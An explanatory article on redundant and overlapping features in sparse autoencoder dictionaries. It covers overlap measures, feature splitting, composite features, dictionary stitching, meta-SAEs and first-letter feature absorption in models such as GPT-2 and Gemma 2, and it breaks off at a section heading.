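# Redundant and overlapping features in sparse dictionaries, and how they are grouped into concepts

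## What a sparse dictionary is and how two features can overlap

A sparse dictionary is a set of directions learned from a neural network's internal activity and used to describe that activity in simpler parts. As a language model processes text, each layer produces a long list of numbers, called an activation vector, for every token (a word or piece of a word). Adding up a few of the dictionary's thousands or millions of directions approximately rebuilds that vector. Each direction in the dictionary is called a feature.

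Researchers hope that each feature matches a concept a person would name, such as "Texas", but the match is often not one to one. Several features may point in almost the same direction or respond to almost the same words, and anyone who wants to know what the network represents has to decide whether to count them as one concept or several.

### Why researchers decompose activations

A neuron, a single unit of the network whose output is one number in such a list, is a poor choice of part to study because it can respond to unrelated kinds of text. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes a small language model in which one neuron responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Someone who sees that this neuron is active learns very little about what the model is processing.

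One likely cause is superposition. A layer of 512 neurons has room for only 512 directions at right angles to one another, but a network can represent many more concepts than that if each has its own direction and the directions overlap slightly. Concepts with overlapping directions interfere when they are present together. This interference is tolerable as long as most concepts are absent most of the time. Korean text and HTTP requests, for example, seldom occur on the same token.

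If this picture is right, the useful parts are directions rather than neurons, and they should outnumber the neurons. Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of between 512 and 131,072 features on a single 512-neuron layer. No measurement of the network determined those sizes. They took no position on whether models are really composed of features or whether features are a convenient description after the fact.

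### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is the small network that researchers most often train to get a sparse dictionary. Its first half, the encoder, takes an activation vector $x$ and computes a strength for every feature:

$$f_i(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_e(x - b_d) + b_e\big)_i$$

Here $W_e$ is a matrix of learned weights with one row per feature, $b_d$ and $b_e$ are learned offsets, and ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. The result $f_i(x)$ is the activation of feature $i$, and the feature "fires" when its activation is above zero. The second half, the decoder, adds up the features' decoder vectors $d_i$, each multiplied by its activation:

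$$\hat{x} = b_d + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$$

Suppose on some token a "Texas" feature has activation 3, a "capital city" feature has activation 2, and all other features are zero. The rebuilt vector is then the offset plus three times the "Texas" decoder vector plus twice the "capital city" decoder vector. A feature's encoder weights determine when it fires, and its decoder vector determines what it adds. Because these are separate sets of numbers, two features can have similar encoder weights but different decoder vectors, or the reverse.

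Training adjusts the weights to bring $\hat{x}$ close to $x$. The squared distance between them is the reconstruction error. Reducing that error gives no reason to use few features, so the training also needs some pressure toward sparsity. The 2023 recipe adds a charge on the total activation, the L1 penalty:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)$$

The constant $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty also makes activations slightly too low, an effect called shrinkage. If a single feature with a decoder vector of length 1 is present at true strength $s$, the activation that minimises this loss is $s - \lambda/2$.

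Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, replaced the penalty with a rule. Their TopK encoder keeps the $k$ largest values and sets the rest to zero:

$$f(x) = \mathrm{TopK}\big(W_e(x - b_d)\big)$$

The loss is then the reconstruction error alone, so there is no L1 shrinkage, and the researcher sets the number of active features directly instead of tuning $\lambda$ to reach it. A later variant, BatchTopK, which *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses for all its SAEs, keeps the $kB$ largest values across a batch of $B$ vectors, so some tokens can use more than $k$ features and others fewer.

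Some reconstruction error always remains. Gao and colleagues trained a dictionary of 16 million features on GPT-4 and then ran GPT-4 with the rebuilt vectors in place of the original ones. With the rebuilt vectors, GPT-4 predicted text about as well as a model trained with 10% of the computation used to train GPT-4.

Neither loss contains a term for overlap between features, but Zhang and Wang (2026) point out in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* that some overlap is still discouraged. Two features with the same encoder weights fire on the same inputs at the same strength, so one feature whose decoder vector is the sum of theirs could replace both with less activity. Nothing similar discourages two features that share a decoder vector but have different encoders. Whether merging features with the same encoder weights lowers the sparsity penalty or frees capacity depends on the sparsity rule. Under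 TopK, merging two exact copies frees one of the $k$ places. Under an L1 penalty with decoder vectors of length 1, merging them leaves the penalty unchanged, because one copy at strength 2 is penalized as much as two copies at strength 1.

Zhang and Wang argue that if a dictionary has more features than the layer has concepts, at whatever level of detail one cares about, the extra features must either never fire or represent the same concept as another feature. Gao and colleagues mention the extreme case, in which an infinitely wide SAE with one active feature per input could reconstruct everything perfectly and have no structure at all. So low error and high sparsity don't show that a dictionary divides concepts the way the network does.

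Researchers also use sparse dictionaries to trace computation from one layer to the next. A transcoder is a sparse dictionary that learns to reproduce the output of an MLP layer (the part of each layer that processes every token separately) from that layer's input, whereas an SAE reproduces its own input. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, use a cross-layer transcoder, whose features read from one layer and write to the MLP outputs of that layer and later ones: $\hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell' \le \ell} W_{dec}^{\ell' \to \ell} a^{\ell'}$, where $a^{\ell'}$ holds the feature activations at layer $\ell'$. They use it to build an attribution graph, which shows how much each active feature contributes to later features and to the output for one prompt. The nodes are the active features, the prompt's tokens, the candidate output tokens and the reconstruction errors. The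 edge from node $s$ to node $t$ has weight $a_s w_{s \to t}$, the source's activation times the connection strength. These weights are well defined because the method freezes the model's attention patterns and normalisation for that prompt, which makes direct effects between features linear. Pruning typically removes nine in ten nodes and reduces the behaviour explained by 20%. The pruned graph often still has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges, so researchers merge similar nodes into supernodes.

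### Three measures of overlap

**Cosine similarity** compares the decoder vectors of two features:

$$\cos(i,j) = \frac{d_i \cdot d_j}{\lVert d_i \rVert \, \lVert d_j \rVert}$$

Decoder cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. It can be computed from the SAE's weights alone, without running any text, which probably explains much of its popularity. *Where Decoder Cosine Similarity Fails for SAE Feature Flow Discovery* (2026) lists what the measure doesn't test, including whether the two features are active on the same tokens and whether one affects the other. The measure is a fair but not strong guide to meaning. Zhang and Wang found a rank correlation of 0.42 between it and the similarity of written explanations of the features.

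**Correlation of activations** requires running text through the model and recording both features at every token. The usual choice is the Pearson correlation. Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, use a version that does not subtract the averages:

$$\rho(i,j) = \frac{\mathbb{E}[f_i f_j]}{\sqrt{\mathbb{E}[f_i^2]\,\mathbb{E}[f_j^2]}}$$

For features that fire rarely, the two versions give nearly the same number. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) computes both cosine and Pearson correlation for each feature, on the grounds that correlation captures entanglement that geometry does not.

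**The Jaccard index** ignores how strongly features fire and only counts tokens. It divides the number of tokens on which both features fire by the number on which at least one does. Suppose feature A fires on 10 tokens, feature B on 9, and both on 8. At least one fires on 10 + 9 − 8 = 11 tokens, so the index is 8/11, or about 0.73, whether the text has 20 tokens or 1,000. The Pearson correlation for the same pair, with each activation treated as on or off, is 0.70 in the shorter text and 0.84 in the longer one, because it also counts the tokens where neither feature fires.

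The index is a poor measure of overlap when one feature fires on many more tokens than the other. If B fires on 8 tokens and all of them are among A's 100, the index is only 0.08, although B never fires without A. Zhang and Wang therefore also compute containment, the share of each feature's tokens on which the other also fires. Here the shares are 1 for B and 0.08 for A. For the pair in the worked example, they are 0.80 and 0.89.

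How often two features fire together also depends on how "together" is defined. In *The Geometry of Concepts*, Li, Michaud and colleagues (2024) counted two features as co-occurring if both fired within the same block of 256 tokens, which picks up shared topics more than shared words. By this loose standard, features that fire together tend to point in similar directions, far more than chance would produce. For example, features for code and mathematics form a region of their own.

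That statement applies to large groups. For a single pair of features, cosine and correlation place no limit on each other, as Suvorikova and colleagues prove with two small constructions. In the first, the activation always lies along a single direction. One feature covers strengths up to 2 and the other covers strengths above 2, so their cosine is 1 but they never fire together. In the second, the activation always contains two perpendicular directions in equal amounts, with one feature for each. These features always fire together at equal strength, even though their cosine is 0. Both dictionaries rebuild the activations exactly, so the training error can't be used to tell which case applies.

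They also show that two nearly parallel decoder vectors can push the model's output in opposite directions. This happens when the later layers respond only to the small component on which the vectors differ, and not to the large component they share.

### Four kinds of overlap

Near-duplicate features have almost the same decoder vector and fire on almost the same inputs. Split siblings are the narrow features that a larger dictionary has in place of a single broad feature in a smaller one. In absorption, a broad feature does not fire on some inputs because a narrower feature fires in its place, as when a "tennis" feature fails to fire on a picture that activates a "tennis racket" feature.

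Two features are neighbours on a concept manifold when they cover adjacent ranges of a continuous property, such as temperature. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) call this tiling in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, because each feature covers a patch of a curve or surface in activation space.

| Kind of overlap | Cosine of decoder vectors | Correlation of activations | Jaccard index |
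|---|---|---|---|
| Near-duplicates: similar directions, same inputs | Close to 1 | High | High |
| Split siblings: similar directions, different inputs | High | About zero | About zero |
| Absorption: related directions, broad feature silent where the narrow one fires | Middling to high | Low | About zero if absorption is complete, higher if it is partial |
| Neighbours on a manifold: similar directions, partly shared inputs | High for close neighbours, falling with distance | Positive if their ranges overlap widely, negative if each range is narrow | Usually in between, near zero for narrow ranges |

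These are tendencies, and no single cutoff on any column sorts the rows. Zhang and Wang classified pairs with a cosine of at least 0.7 by where the features fire. In the average SAE, 29.9% of the pairs looked like duplicates, with each feature firing on at least 80% of the other's tokens. Another 21.5% fired in almost entirely separate places, 15.3% had one feature's tokens mostly inside the other's, and the remaining 33.3% partly overlapped. Merging every pair above the cutoff would therefore mostly combine features that don't look like duplicates. One pair, with a cosine of 0.759, had a feature for "they" and a feature for "he" and "she". The two never fired on the same token in fresh text, and merging them would erase the difference between plural and singular.

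Raising the cosine threshold does not solve this. *Beyond Redundancy* (2025) counts two features as similar only above 0.9, but in Suvorikova and colleagues' idealised model of splitting, the siblings share one decoder vector, so their cosine is 1. Lowering the threshold brings in other cases. In their model of absorption, the cosine between the broad feature and the one that absorbed it is 0.71 if the broad and narrow components are equally strong where they occur together.

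The Jaccard index has a different problem, which is that two unrelated features normally score near zero. Among Zhang and Wang's comparison pairs, which had cosines below 0.3, 80% fired at separate places. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) likewise finds that rare features routinely fall below a Jaccard cutoff of 0.1 by chance. Correlation has the same problem. Two features that each fire on one token in a thousand, and never together, have a Pearson correlation of about −0.001, whether or not they are related.

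High overlap values are ambiguous too. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?*, Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues (2026) studied SAEs trained on image data and flagged sibling features as potentially redundant when their Jaccard index exceeded 0.5. About 1,700 features in one SAE met this threshold. They concluded that it is hard to automatically distinguish very similar features from truly redundant ones, and that this is a general problem with SAEs. They also describe a soft form of absorption in which both features fire but the broad one tends to weaken as the narrow one strengthens, which a count of shared tokens would miss.

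Using two measures together helps. Zhang and Wang took pairs of features that had similar directions but fired separately, the pattern expected of split siblings, and had a language model read the contexts in which each feature fired. The model judged twice whether the two features were distinct subclasses of one parent concept. It said yes both times for 15.8% of the pairs, compared with 3.3% of the low-cosine controls. About half of the pairs had too little evidence to judge, so the true share could be much higher. The two measures only produced candidates, and a person or model still had to read the text to judge them.

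### Two questions for every case

The first step is to decide which grouping the evidence supports. Near-duplicates can be merged into one feature with little loss. Sibling features produced by splitting, and absorbed features, should be grouped under a shared parent but kept distinct. Neighbours on a manifold should be grouped in a way that preserves their order.

Whether two features belong in one group also depends on what the grouping is for. In an SAE for the small language model Pythia-160M, Zhang and Wang found one feature that fires on "the" and another that fires on possessives such as "whose". The two had a cosine similarity of 0.74 but fired together on only 7 of 366 tokens. When the researchers added each decoder vector to the model's activations on 18 prompts where neither feature was active, both raised the score of "aim" as the next word by similar amounts (0.556 and 0.611).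 It would be reasonable to group the features when tracing what pushes the model toward "aim", but not when studying what the model has detected in the text. The test used only one target word and 18 handwritten prompts, so it is weak evidence for any broader claim.

The overlap between two features may be in the model, or it may be an artifact of the dictionary's size, training objective or random start. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) looked at how close each decoder vector lies to its nearest neighbour in Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models. Tiling would produce close neighbours, but some of the near-identical features seemed to be a by-product of training. The paper offers only a guess at the cause, which is that the SAE may have begun to tile a manifold and training then switched off one of two features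 that had come too close.

Bhalla and colleagues point out that many different tilings, or ways of dividing a curve among features, can represent the same curve equally well, so two training runs may divide it in different places. In that case the curve is in the model, but the boundaries between features are an artifact of the training run.

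## One feature becoming several as the dictionary grows

In feature splitting, a larger dictionary has several narrower features in place of one broad feature. Grouping the narrower features under a shared parent makes sense if the model treats the cases they represent differently. But if the split happened because it reduced the number of active features per token, each narrower feature may be better described as a combination of broader concepts.

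### Base64 and "the" in a one-layer model

In 2023, Bricken and colleagues described feature splitting in the model whose single MLP layer has 512 neurons. Their clearest example is base64, a way of writing data as a string of letters, digits and a few symbols. Their dictionary of 512 features had one base64 feature, which seemed to fire on every token of such a string. The dictionary of 4,096 features had three, and the one with 16,384 had many more.

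Together, the three features covered about the same tokens as the single one. One fired mostly on letters and another mostly on digits. These two predicted largely the same next tokens, except that the digit feature predicted another digit much less strongly. The researchers traced the difference to the tokenizer, which cuts text into tokens and joins neighbouring digits. Because "89" becomes one token, a token "8" never comes before a token "9". A single-digit token therefore gives information about the next token, even in a random string.

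The remaining feature was harder to explain. It responded strongly to "ICAgICAg", which is base64 for six spaces. The researchers decoded the strings that activated it most and found stretches of ordinary text characters (ASCII). The top examples for the letter and digit features contained no such stretches when decoded.

Features for the word "the" split much further, and one of the larger dictionaries had over a hundred that responded mainly to "the" in different contexts. In the smallest dictionary, a feature for "the" in mathematical prose raised the scores of words like "denominator" and "theorem". The dictionary with 16,384 features had a version for machine learning that raised the scores of "dataset" and "classifier", and one for abstract algebra that raised those of "quotient" and "subgroup". Training a dictionary uses only the layer's activations, not the model's predictions, so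 these sensible differences in prediction are some evidence that the features reflect the model.

Features that split from the same parent also lay close together. The researchers placed the decoder vectors from three dictionaries on one two-dimensional map, using a method designed to keep near neighbours together. The base64 features formed one tight cluster and the Arabic script features formed another. Features could both split and merge from one dictionary size to the next, so the links between sizes did not form a tree, and a narrow feature may have more than one parent.

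### Two accounts of splitting

Bricken and colleagues conjectured that there is an ideal set of "true features" that a dictionary of unlimited size would return. On this account, the most specific features are the true ones, and a small dictionary merges each cluster of them into a few broader ones. Features in a cluster have similar directions because they have similar effects. For example, features for full stops in different contexts would all predict a space and a capital letter. If this is right, a small dictionary is a usable summary of a large one, and finding the correct number of features matters less than it seems.

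The blurring account also explains why some features in the small dictionaries fired on every instance of a single token, such as a "P" at the start of a word. These features had seemed pointless, because a model can predict what usually follows a given token without using its MLP layer. In larger dictionaries, many "P" features replaced the single one, each for a different context and with different predictions.

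In *Do sparse autoencoders find "true features"?*, Demian Till (2024) argued the opposite. The model may have one direction for "the" and another for mathematical text, and the feature for "the" in mathematics may combine the two. A large dictionary would then contain such composites because they lower the sparsity penalty.

A small example shows the reward for giving a combination of concepts its own feature. Suppose "the", mathematics and chess have directions at right angles to each other, and each has strength 1 whenever it is present. A dictionary with room for three features can give one to each concept, or it can leave out chess, which is rare, and use the third feature for "the" and mathematics occurring together.

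| | One feature each for "the", mathematics and chess | Features for "the" alone, mathematics alone and the pair |
|---|---|---|
| "The" outside mathematics (10 tokens) | 10 activations | 10 activations |
| Mathematics without "the" (10 tokens) | 10 | 10 |
| Both together (30 tokens) | 60 | 30 |
| Chess (2 tokens) | 2 | 0 |
| Total activations | 82 | 50 |
| Total activation strength (what L1 charges for) | 82 | 62.4 |
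| Squared reconstruction error | 0 | 2 |

The pair feature saves 30 activations on the shared tokens. The L1 saving there is smaller because the pair feature must fire at about 1.41, the length of the sum of two perpendicular unit vectors. Leaving out chess still lowers the total loss whenever the penalty constant $\lambda$ is above about 0.1. Under TopK, the pair feature frees one of the $k$ places for another feature.

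The combined feature improves sparsity only if the separate features for "the" and mathematics stay inactive when both concepts are present, so the encoder has to learn weights that suppress them. This suppression resembles absorption. A fourth feature in the dictionary could represent chess again, but Till worried that the optimiser might use it for another frequent combination, or for the same pair in different proportions.

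Similar directions don't help to choose between the accounts, because they are expected under both. If the directions for "the", mathematics and physics are perpendicular and equally strong, the composites for "the" in mathematics and "the" in physics have a cosine similarity of 0.5, because they share one of their two components. Composites that share two of their three components, such as "the" in topology and "the" in algebra within mathematics, have a cosine similarity of 0.67. So composites would also form clusters that tighten as the features become more specific.

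Till proposed adding a penalty on cosine similarity between features, then checking whether the vector for "the" in mathematics is roughly a sum of the vectors for its parts. A commenter on the post reported a quick trial on a one-layer model with 8,192 features, in which the penalty lowered the reconstruction score from 0.846 to 0.828. This suggests that the penalty does little harm to reconstruction, but the trial did not check whether the resulting features were closer to the model's own.

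Anders, Neo and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models*, tested the argument on data whose true features they knew. The data had two sets of two features, like two colours and two shapes, and every example combined one from each set. They trained a tiny network to store these features in two dimensions, then trained SAEs on its activations. The SAEs mostly learned the pairs, across a hundredfold range of both learning rate and penalty strength. When 75% of the examples contained only one feature, the SAEs found the true features more often, but still not reliably. A cosine penalty did not help, because the directions of the four pairs are as widely spaced as those of the four true features, only rotated.

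The experiment rather favours composites, as Anders and colleagues partly acknowledge. When every example is a pair, the pairs may be the more natural description. There are also only four possible pairs, the same number as the true features, so the dictionary needs no extra entries to learn pairs. With ten colours and ten shapes there would be 100 pairs and 20 features, and they expected SAEs to do better there.

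Bricken and colleagues had already acknowledged that the L1 penalty might push too far toward sparsity, but they doubted that all such features were just composites of simpler ones. If a model represents "the" and physics separately, it can only add its prediction of the words that usually follow "the" to its prediction of the words that are common in physics. A dedicated unit for the combination can make a sharper prediction than that sum. The two accounts can therefore be separated without relying on geometry, by checking whether the effect of the combined feature exceeds the combined effect of its parts.

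If a network had a definite number of true features, the error curve might also bend at the dictionary size beyond which adding features hardly reduces the error. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) reported finding no such bend in small networks that classify handwritten digits. The features were templates for whole digits drawn in slightly different ways, with no separate features for lines or loops. The researchers could not tell whether these templates were true features or just clusters of similar images.

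Splitting could also have a cause that fits neither account. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) proves that splitting is unavoidable when a model feature occupies several dimensions and the dictionary is limited to fewer active features than dimensions to represent it. For example, if a concept can point anywhere in a plane and only one dictionary feature can fire for it, low reconstruction error requires many features spread around the plane.

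### Over-splitting when the variables are known

Nobody knows in advance what a layer represents in ordinary text, so *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2024) uses a task that researchers had already analysed in detail. In this task, GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI language model, completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to", where the right answer is "Mary". Three variables matter: the name that appears once, the name that appears twice, and which of the two comes first, which has only two possible values.

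The researchers first built a dictionary from labels. For each value of each variable, they averaged the activations over all prompts with that value and subtracted the overall average. Three of these vectors, one per variable, together approximated an activation well. They could change the order variable by subtracting the vector for its current value and adding the vector for the other value. Across the variables and parts of the model they tested, such edits gave the same answer as inserting real activations from a changed prompt more than 80% of the time. So a dictionary with only two order features worked.

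In one attention head (a component that moves information between tokens), SAEs trained on the same kind of prompts instead split the order variable into ten or more features. Each feature fired on a small set of prompts that shared the same order. The sets barely overlapped, and the researchers could not find a meaning that distinguished one set from another.

The SAEs split features into several while missing other information. At the same place in the model, even with up to 8,192 features available, they never found clear features for more than 22 of the repeated names, out of 216 names in the data. Makelov and colleagues attribute these gaps mainly to the vectors for repeated names being slightly smaller.

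Random variation between training runs doesn't fully explain the splitting, because the order features resembled each other more than expected by chance, both across random starts and across training datasets. To look for another cause, Makelov and colleagues built artificial data from two clouds of points in 100 dimensions, with centres at $+\mu$ and $-\mu$. A dictionary of 1,000 features, built from random samples of the data, had a lower total loss than the best two-feature dictionary at every penalty strength they tried, even though the desired result is one feature per cloud. They estimated the losses for unlimited data, so overfitting can't be the reason.

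A likely reason is that most of the variation in the data is within the clouds. Each centre has a squared length of 4, while the random spread around it has an average squared length of 100. Two features can identify a point's cloud, but extra features can also reconstruct some of the spread. The pieces of the order variable might likewise capture variation that the three labels leave out. Makelov and colleagues add that the splitting need not be a failure, since a two-valued variable may not be part of the sparsest description of the activations. But for understanding how the model does this task, the pieces belong in two groups, one for each order.

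### Stitching two dictionaries together

Bussmann and Leask proposed, in *Stitching SAEs of different sizes*, moving features from a larger dictionary into a smaller one to find out what the larger one adds. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) developed the method in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*. They define canonical units as a unique, complete and atomic set of features, where atomic means that no feature breaks down into smaller ones. They trained eight SAEs, with 768 to 98,304 features, on layer 8 of GPT-2 Small. They also used two Gemma Scope SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, with 16,384 and 32,768 features.

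An SAE's output is a sum of separate contributions, so features from two SAEs can go into one sum:

$$\hat{x} = b + \sum_{i \in S} f_i(x)\, d_i + \sum_{j \in L} f_j(x)\, d_j$$

Here $S$ is the set of features kept from the small dictionary, $L$ is the set taken from the large one, and $b$ is a weighted average of the two dictionaries' offsets. Suppose $S$ is the whole small dictionary and $L$ contains one feature. If the reconstruction error falls, the new feature adds information that the small dictionary lacked. If the error rises, the small dictionary already covered the feature's information, and the sum now contains it twice.

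Testing every combination would take too long, so the researchers sorted features by cosine similarity. A feature $j$ in the large dictionary counts as novel if even its closest match in the small one falls below a threshold:

$$\max_{i}\, \cos(d_j, d_i) < \theta$$

All others count as reconstruction features. The researchers set $\theta$ at the value where adding a feature tended to stop helping, about 0.7 for GPT-2 and 0.4 for Gemma. This difference is another reason not to reuse one model's cosine cutoff for another.

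Of the 1,536 features in the second-smallest GPT-2 dictionary, 657 (43%) were novel compared with the dictionary of 768. Adding all of them to the smaller dictionary cut its error by almost 10%. When Leask and colleagues compared dictionaries of equal size, only 6% of features were novel, so retraining alone produces far fewer novel features than were found here.

One novel feature in the larger dictionary fires on the phrase "make sure". Its closest matches in the smaller dictionary have a cosine of only about 0.3. On tokens where it fires, the smaller dictionary's error is 0.59 higher than elsewhere, compared with 0.29 for the larger dictionary. Small dictionaries therefore miss some features entirely, which we would not expect if they only blurred features together.

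Reconstruction features have to be swapped in, because adding them would count the same information twice. The researchers linked every pair of features across the two dictionaries whose cosine exceeded the threshold. They then swapped each connected group as a unit, replacing the small dictionary's features with the large dictionary's. These swaps almost always reduced the number of active features. They also reduced error on average in the main experiment, although a plot of individual swaps shows that most raised it. By adding novel features and then swapping groups, the researchers could move step by step from 768 features to 12,288.

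Some groups contained one broad feature and two narrower ones, which is ordinary splitting. In others, one feature from the large dictionary was close to several from the small one. Leask and colleagues illustrate this with coloured shapes. A small dictionary can represent three colours and three shapes with six features, two of which fire for a blue square. A larger dictionary can have nine features, one for each combination, so only one fires. Merging a connected group into one concept would be a mistake here, because "blue square" would join "blue" to "square", and other combinations could then link all the colours and shapes. The "blue square" feature should belong to both the "blue" group and the "square" group.

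### Breaking decoder vectors into parts

If features in large dictionaries are combinations, it should be possible to take them apart. To do this, Leask and colleagues trained a meta-SAE, an SAE whose training data are the decoder vectors of another SAE. The meta-SAE reconstructs each decoder vector from a few meta-features.

A second sparse dictionary, trained on the 49,152 decoder vectors of a GPT-2 dictionary, had 2,304 meta-features, with about four active for each vector on average. A feature for Albert Einstein broke into meta-features for science and scientists, famous people, space and astronomy, German, electricity, and words starting with a capital E. A feature for rugby broke into meta-features for sports activities, sports leagues, Ireland, and words starting with R.

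Many meta-features closely matched features in a smaller, ordinary GPT-2 dictionary of 3,072 features. Replacing the meta-features' directions with directions from an ordinary dictionary of similar size, then retraining the encoder, made reconstruction only slightly worse. This is better evidence that the larger dictionary's features are composites than the readable labels are, because the smaller dictionary learned its directions from activations and not from the larger dictionary.

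Leask and colleagues also tested the labels by giving a language model the descriptions of a feature's parts and asking it to pick the matching feature from five options. It chose correctly for 73% of 1,000 features, compared with the 20% expected from guessing. However, the four wrong options were random features, so one or two accurate descriptions would often be enough. Knowing that a feature involves science and Germany makes Einstein easy to pick from a random list, even if the other descriptions are wrong.

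"Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis" concludes that features in large dictionaries are often not atomic. The evidence supports this well for decoder vectors, many of which are roughly sums of a few directions that other features share. It is weaker evidence about how the model works, because the meta-SAE used to find these directions has its own sparsity objective and size. With 2,304 meta-features for 49,152 vectors, it cannot give each vector its own entry, so it has to look for shared directions. A meta-SAE of a different size could produce different parts, and the meta-features could themselves be composites, for the same reason as the features they describe.

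The decomposition is also incomplete. The meta-SAE explained 55.47% of the variance of the decoder vectors. Some of the remainder may be noise, and some may be specific to Einstein. Even a complete decomposition wouldn't show whether the model has a dedicated direction for Einstein. Such a direction may lie near those for scientists and Germans simply because they all make similar next words more likely, as Bricken and colleagues suggested for features in general. A meta-SAE would find the same parts either way. Telling the cases apart would require changing the activations and checking whether later layers respond to Einstein differently from the sum of the parts, which the meta-SAE experiments didn't do.

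Leask and colleagues recommend choosing a dictionary size to suit the task. In their tests of how well single features identify known properties of text, the best size varied by dataset. They used only two language models and did not study the largest dictionaries. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg later reported in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) that some broad features lost at middle sizes return in larger dictionaries.

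*MetaSAEs* (Levinson, 2026) later discouraged composites by training an SAE on GPT-2 Large with a penalty on any decoder vector that a meta-SAE could easily rebuild. Compared with an ordinary SAE, the average correlation between features, each treated as on or off, fell by 7.5%. A score for how accurately text descriptions fit the features rose from 0.230 to 0.248, although only 51.6% of matched features improved. Reconstruction error rose by 9.3%.

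The penalty caused more splitting. The ordinary SAE had one feature for the word "too", while the penalised SAE had separate features for "too hot" and "me too". The word has a different meaning in each phrase, so the narrower features are easier to justify here than the broad one. At its strongest setting, the penalty increased the correlations between features, and Levinson suggests it was forcing apart directions that share real structure. Levinson also thinks a separate feature for Einstein may still be justified.

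## First-letter features that miss some of their words

Feature absorption occurs when a broad feature that otherwise looks intact fails to fire on some of its inputs because a narrower feature fires instead. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) named the problem and measured it with a spelling task. In the paper's clearest case, the model still uses the broad concept on the inputs that the broad feature misses, so the gap comes from how the dictionary was trained.

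### The spelling task

The prompt contains a few solved examples, such as "tartan has the first letter: T", and the language model has to give the first letter of another word, such as "dog". Each word is a single token. The model's input doesn't include the letters inside a token, so it must have learned that "dog" starts with D. Gemma 2 2B does this task well, so its activation vector at "dog" probably encodes the letter.

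To check, the researchers trained a linear probe, a classifier that multiplies each number in the activation vector by a learned weight and adds up the results. The weights for one letter form a direction in activation space. They trained the probe on 80% of the words and ran all their tests on the rest. If the probe identifies from a word's vector that the word starts with S, but the dictionary's S feature does not activate, the feature has missed information that was in the vector.

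The S feature was the one whose encoder weights aligned most closely with the probe's S direction. Choosing the feature that best predicted the letter by itself gave nearly the same results. No Gemma Scope dictionary had letter features that classified words as well as the probe did. In dictionaries with few active features per token, the letter features were usually right when they fired but missed many words. In dictionaries with many active features per token, they missed fewer words but also fired on wrong ones.

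Some of the gaps are ordinary splitting. One dictionary had a feature for tokens starting with a capital L and another for tokens starting with a lowercase l. Chanin and colleagues did not want to count this as absorption, so they allowed a letter to have several features. They added features one at a time to a small classifier and accepted each one that raised its F1 score by more than 0.03. (F1 runs from 0 to 1 and falls both when a classifier misses words and when it raises false alarms.)

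### The word "short"

One dictionary for layer 3 of Gemma 2 2B has about 16,000 features, of which 59 are active on an average token. Its feature 6510 looks like a "starts with S" feature and has an F1 score of 0.81. It does not fire on "short", although the probe detects the initial S and the model can spell the word. Feature 1085 fires instead, as it does on "SHORT" and other variants of the word.

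The decoder vector of feature 1085 has a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the probe's S direction, about a fifth that of feature 6510, the S feature. But feature 1085 fires about five times as strongly, so it adds about as much of the S direction as feature 6510 normally would.

The researchers then tested whether the model uses that S component. They set one feature at a time to zero, which is called ablation, and measured how far the correct letter's score fell relative to the average of the other letters. Ablating feature 1085 lowered this relative score by more than 6, while ablating any other feature had an effect well below 0.5. The large effect disappeared when they removed the S direction from feature 1085's contribution before repeating the test. The model therefore uses the same direction for the S in "short" as in other words, and the exception for "short" exists only in the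 dictionary.

### Scoring absorption

To count such cases, Chanin and colleagues took the words whose first letter the probe identified correctly and looked for those on which none of the letter's features fired. For each of these words they estimated the ablation effect of every active feature. They counted an absorption if the feature with the largest effect had a cosine above 0.025 with the probe direction and its effect exceeded the next largest by at least 1.0. The absorption rate is

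$$\text{absorption rate} = \frac{\text{number of absorptions}}{\text{number of words the probe gets right}}$$

If the probe recognises 400 words starting with S and absorption occurs on 40 of them, the rate is 0.10. The researchers picked the thresholds by looking at examples, and they expect any lead between 0.5 and 3.0 would work as well.

The rate is probably too low. It leaves out words on which the letter feature fires weakly and words on which several features together represent the letter. The measurement also stops at layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B. By about layer 18, the model has copied the letter to the end of the prompt, where it produces its answer, so ablating features at the word itself no longer has much effect.

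Chanin and colleagues measured absorption in Gemma Scope dictionaries with about 16,000 and 65,000 features. They also trained their own SAEs on the first eight layers of Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen2 0.5B, using an L1 penalty for both models and also TopK for Llama. They found absorption in every dictionary they tested. Wider dictionaries and those with fewer active features had more of it. The rate showed no clear pattern across layers, but it differed widely between letters.

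*SAEBench* (2025), a public set of tests for SAEs, adapted the score to count cases where the first-letter feature fires weakly or several features share the absorption. It also replaces ablations with a measure of how much each feature adds along the probe direction. *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models* (2025) describes this measure as more consistent across layers. Two later groups used the benchmark on BatchTopK dictionaries with 65,536 features for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. With 40 active features per token, Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025) measured an absorption rate of 0.49 in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*. With 100 active features, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured an average of 0.19 over five training runs in *C²R*. The difference fits the finding that sparser dictionaries absorb more,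 although the two groups also trained on different text.

### Why sparsity rewards absorption

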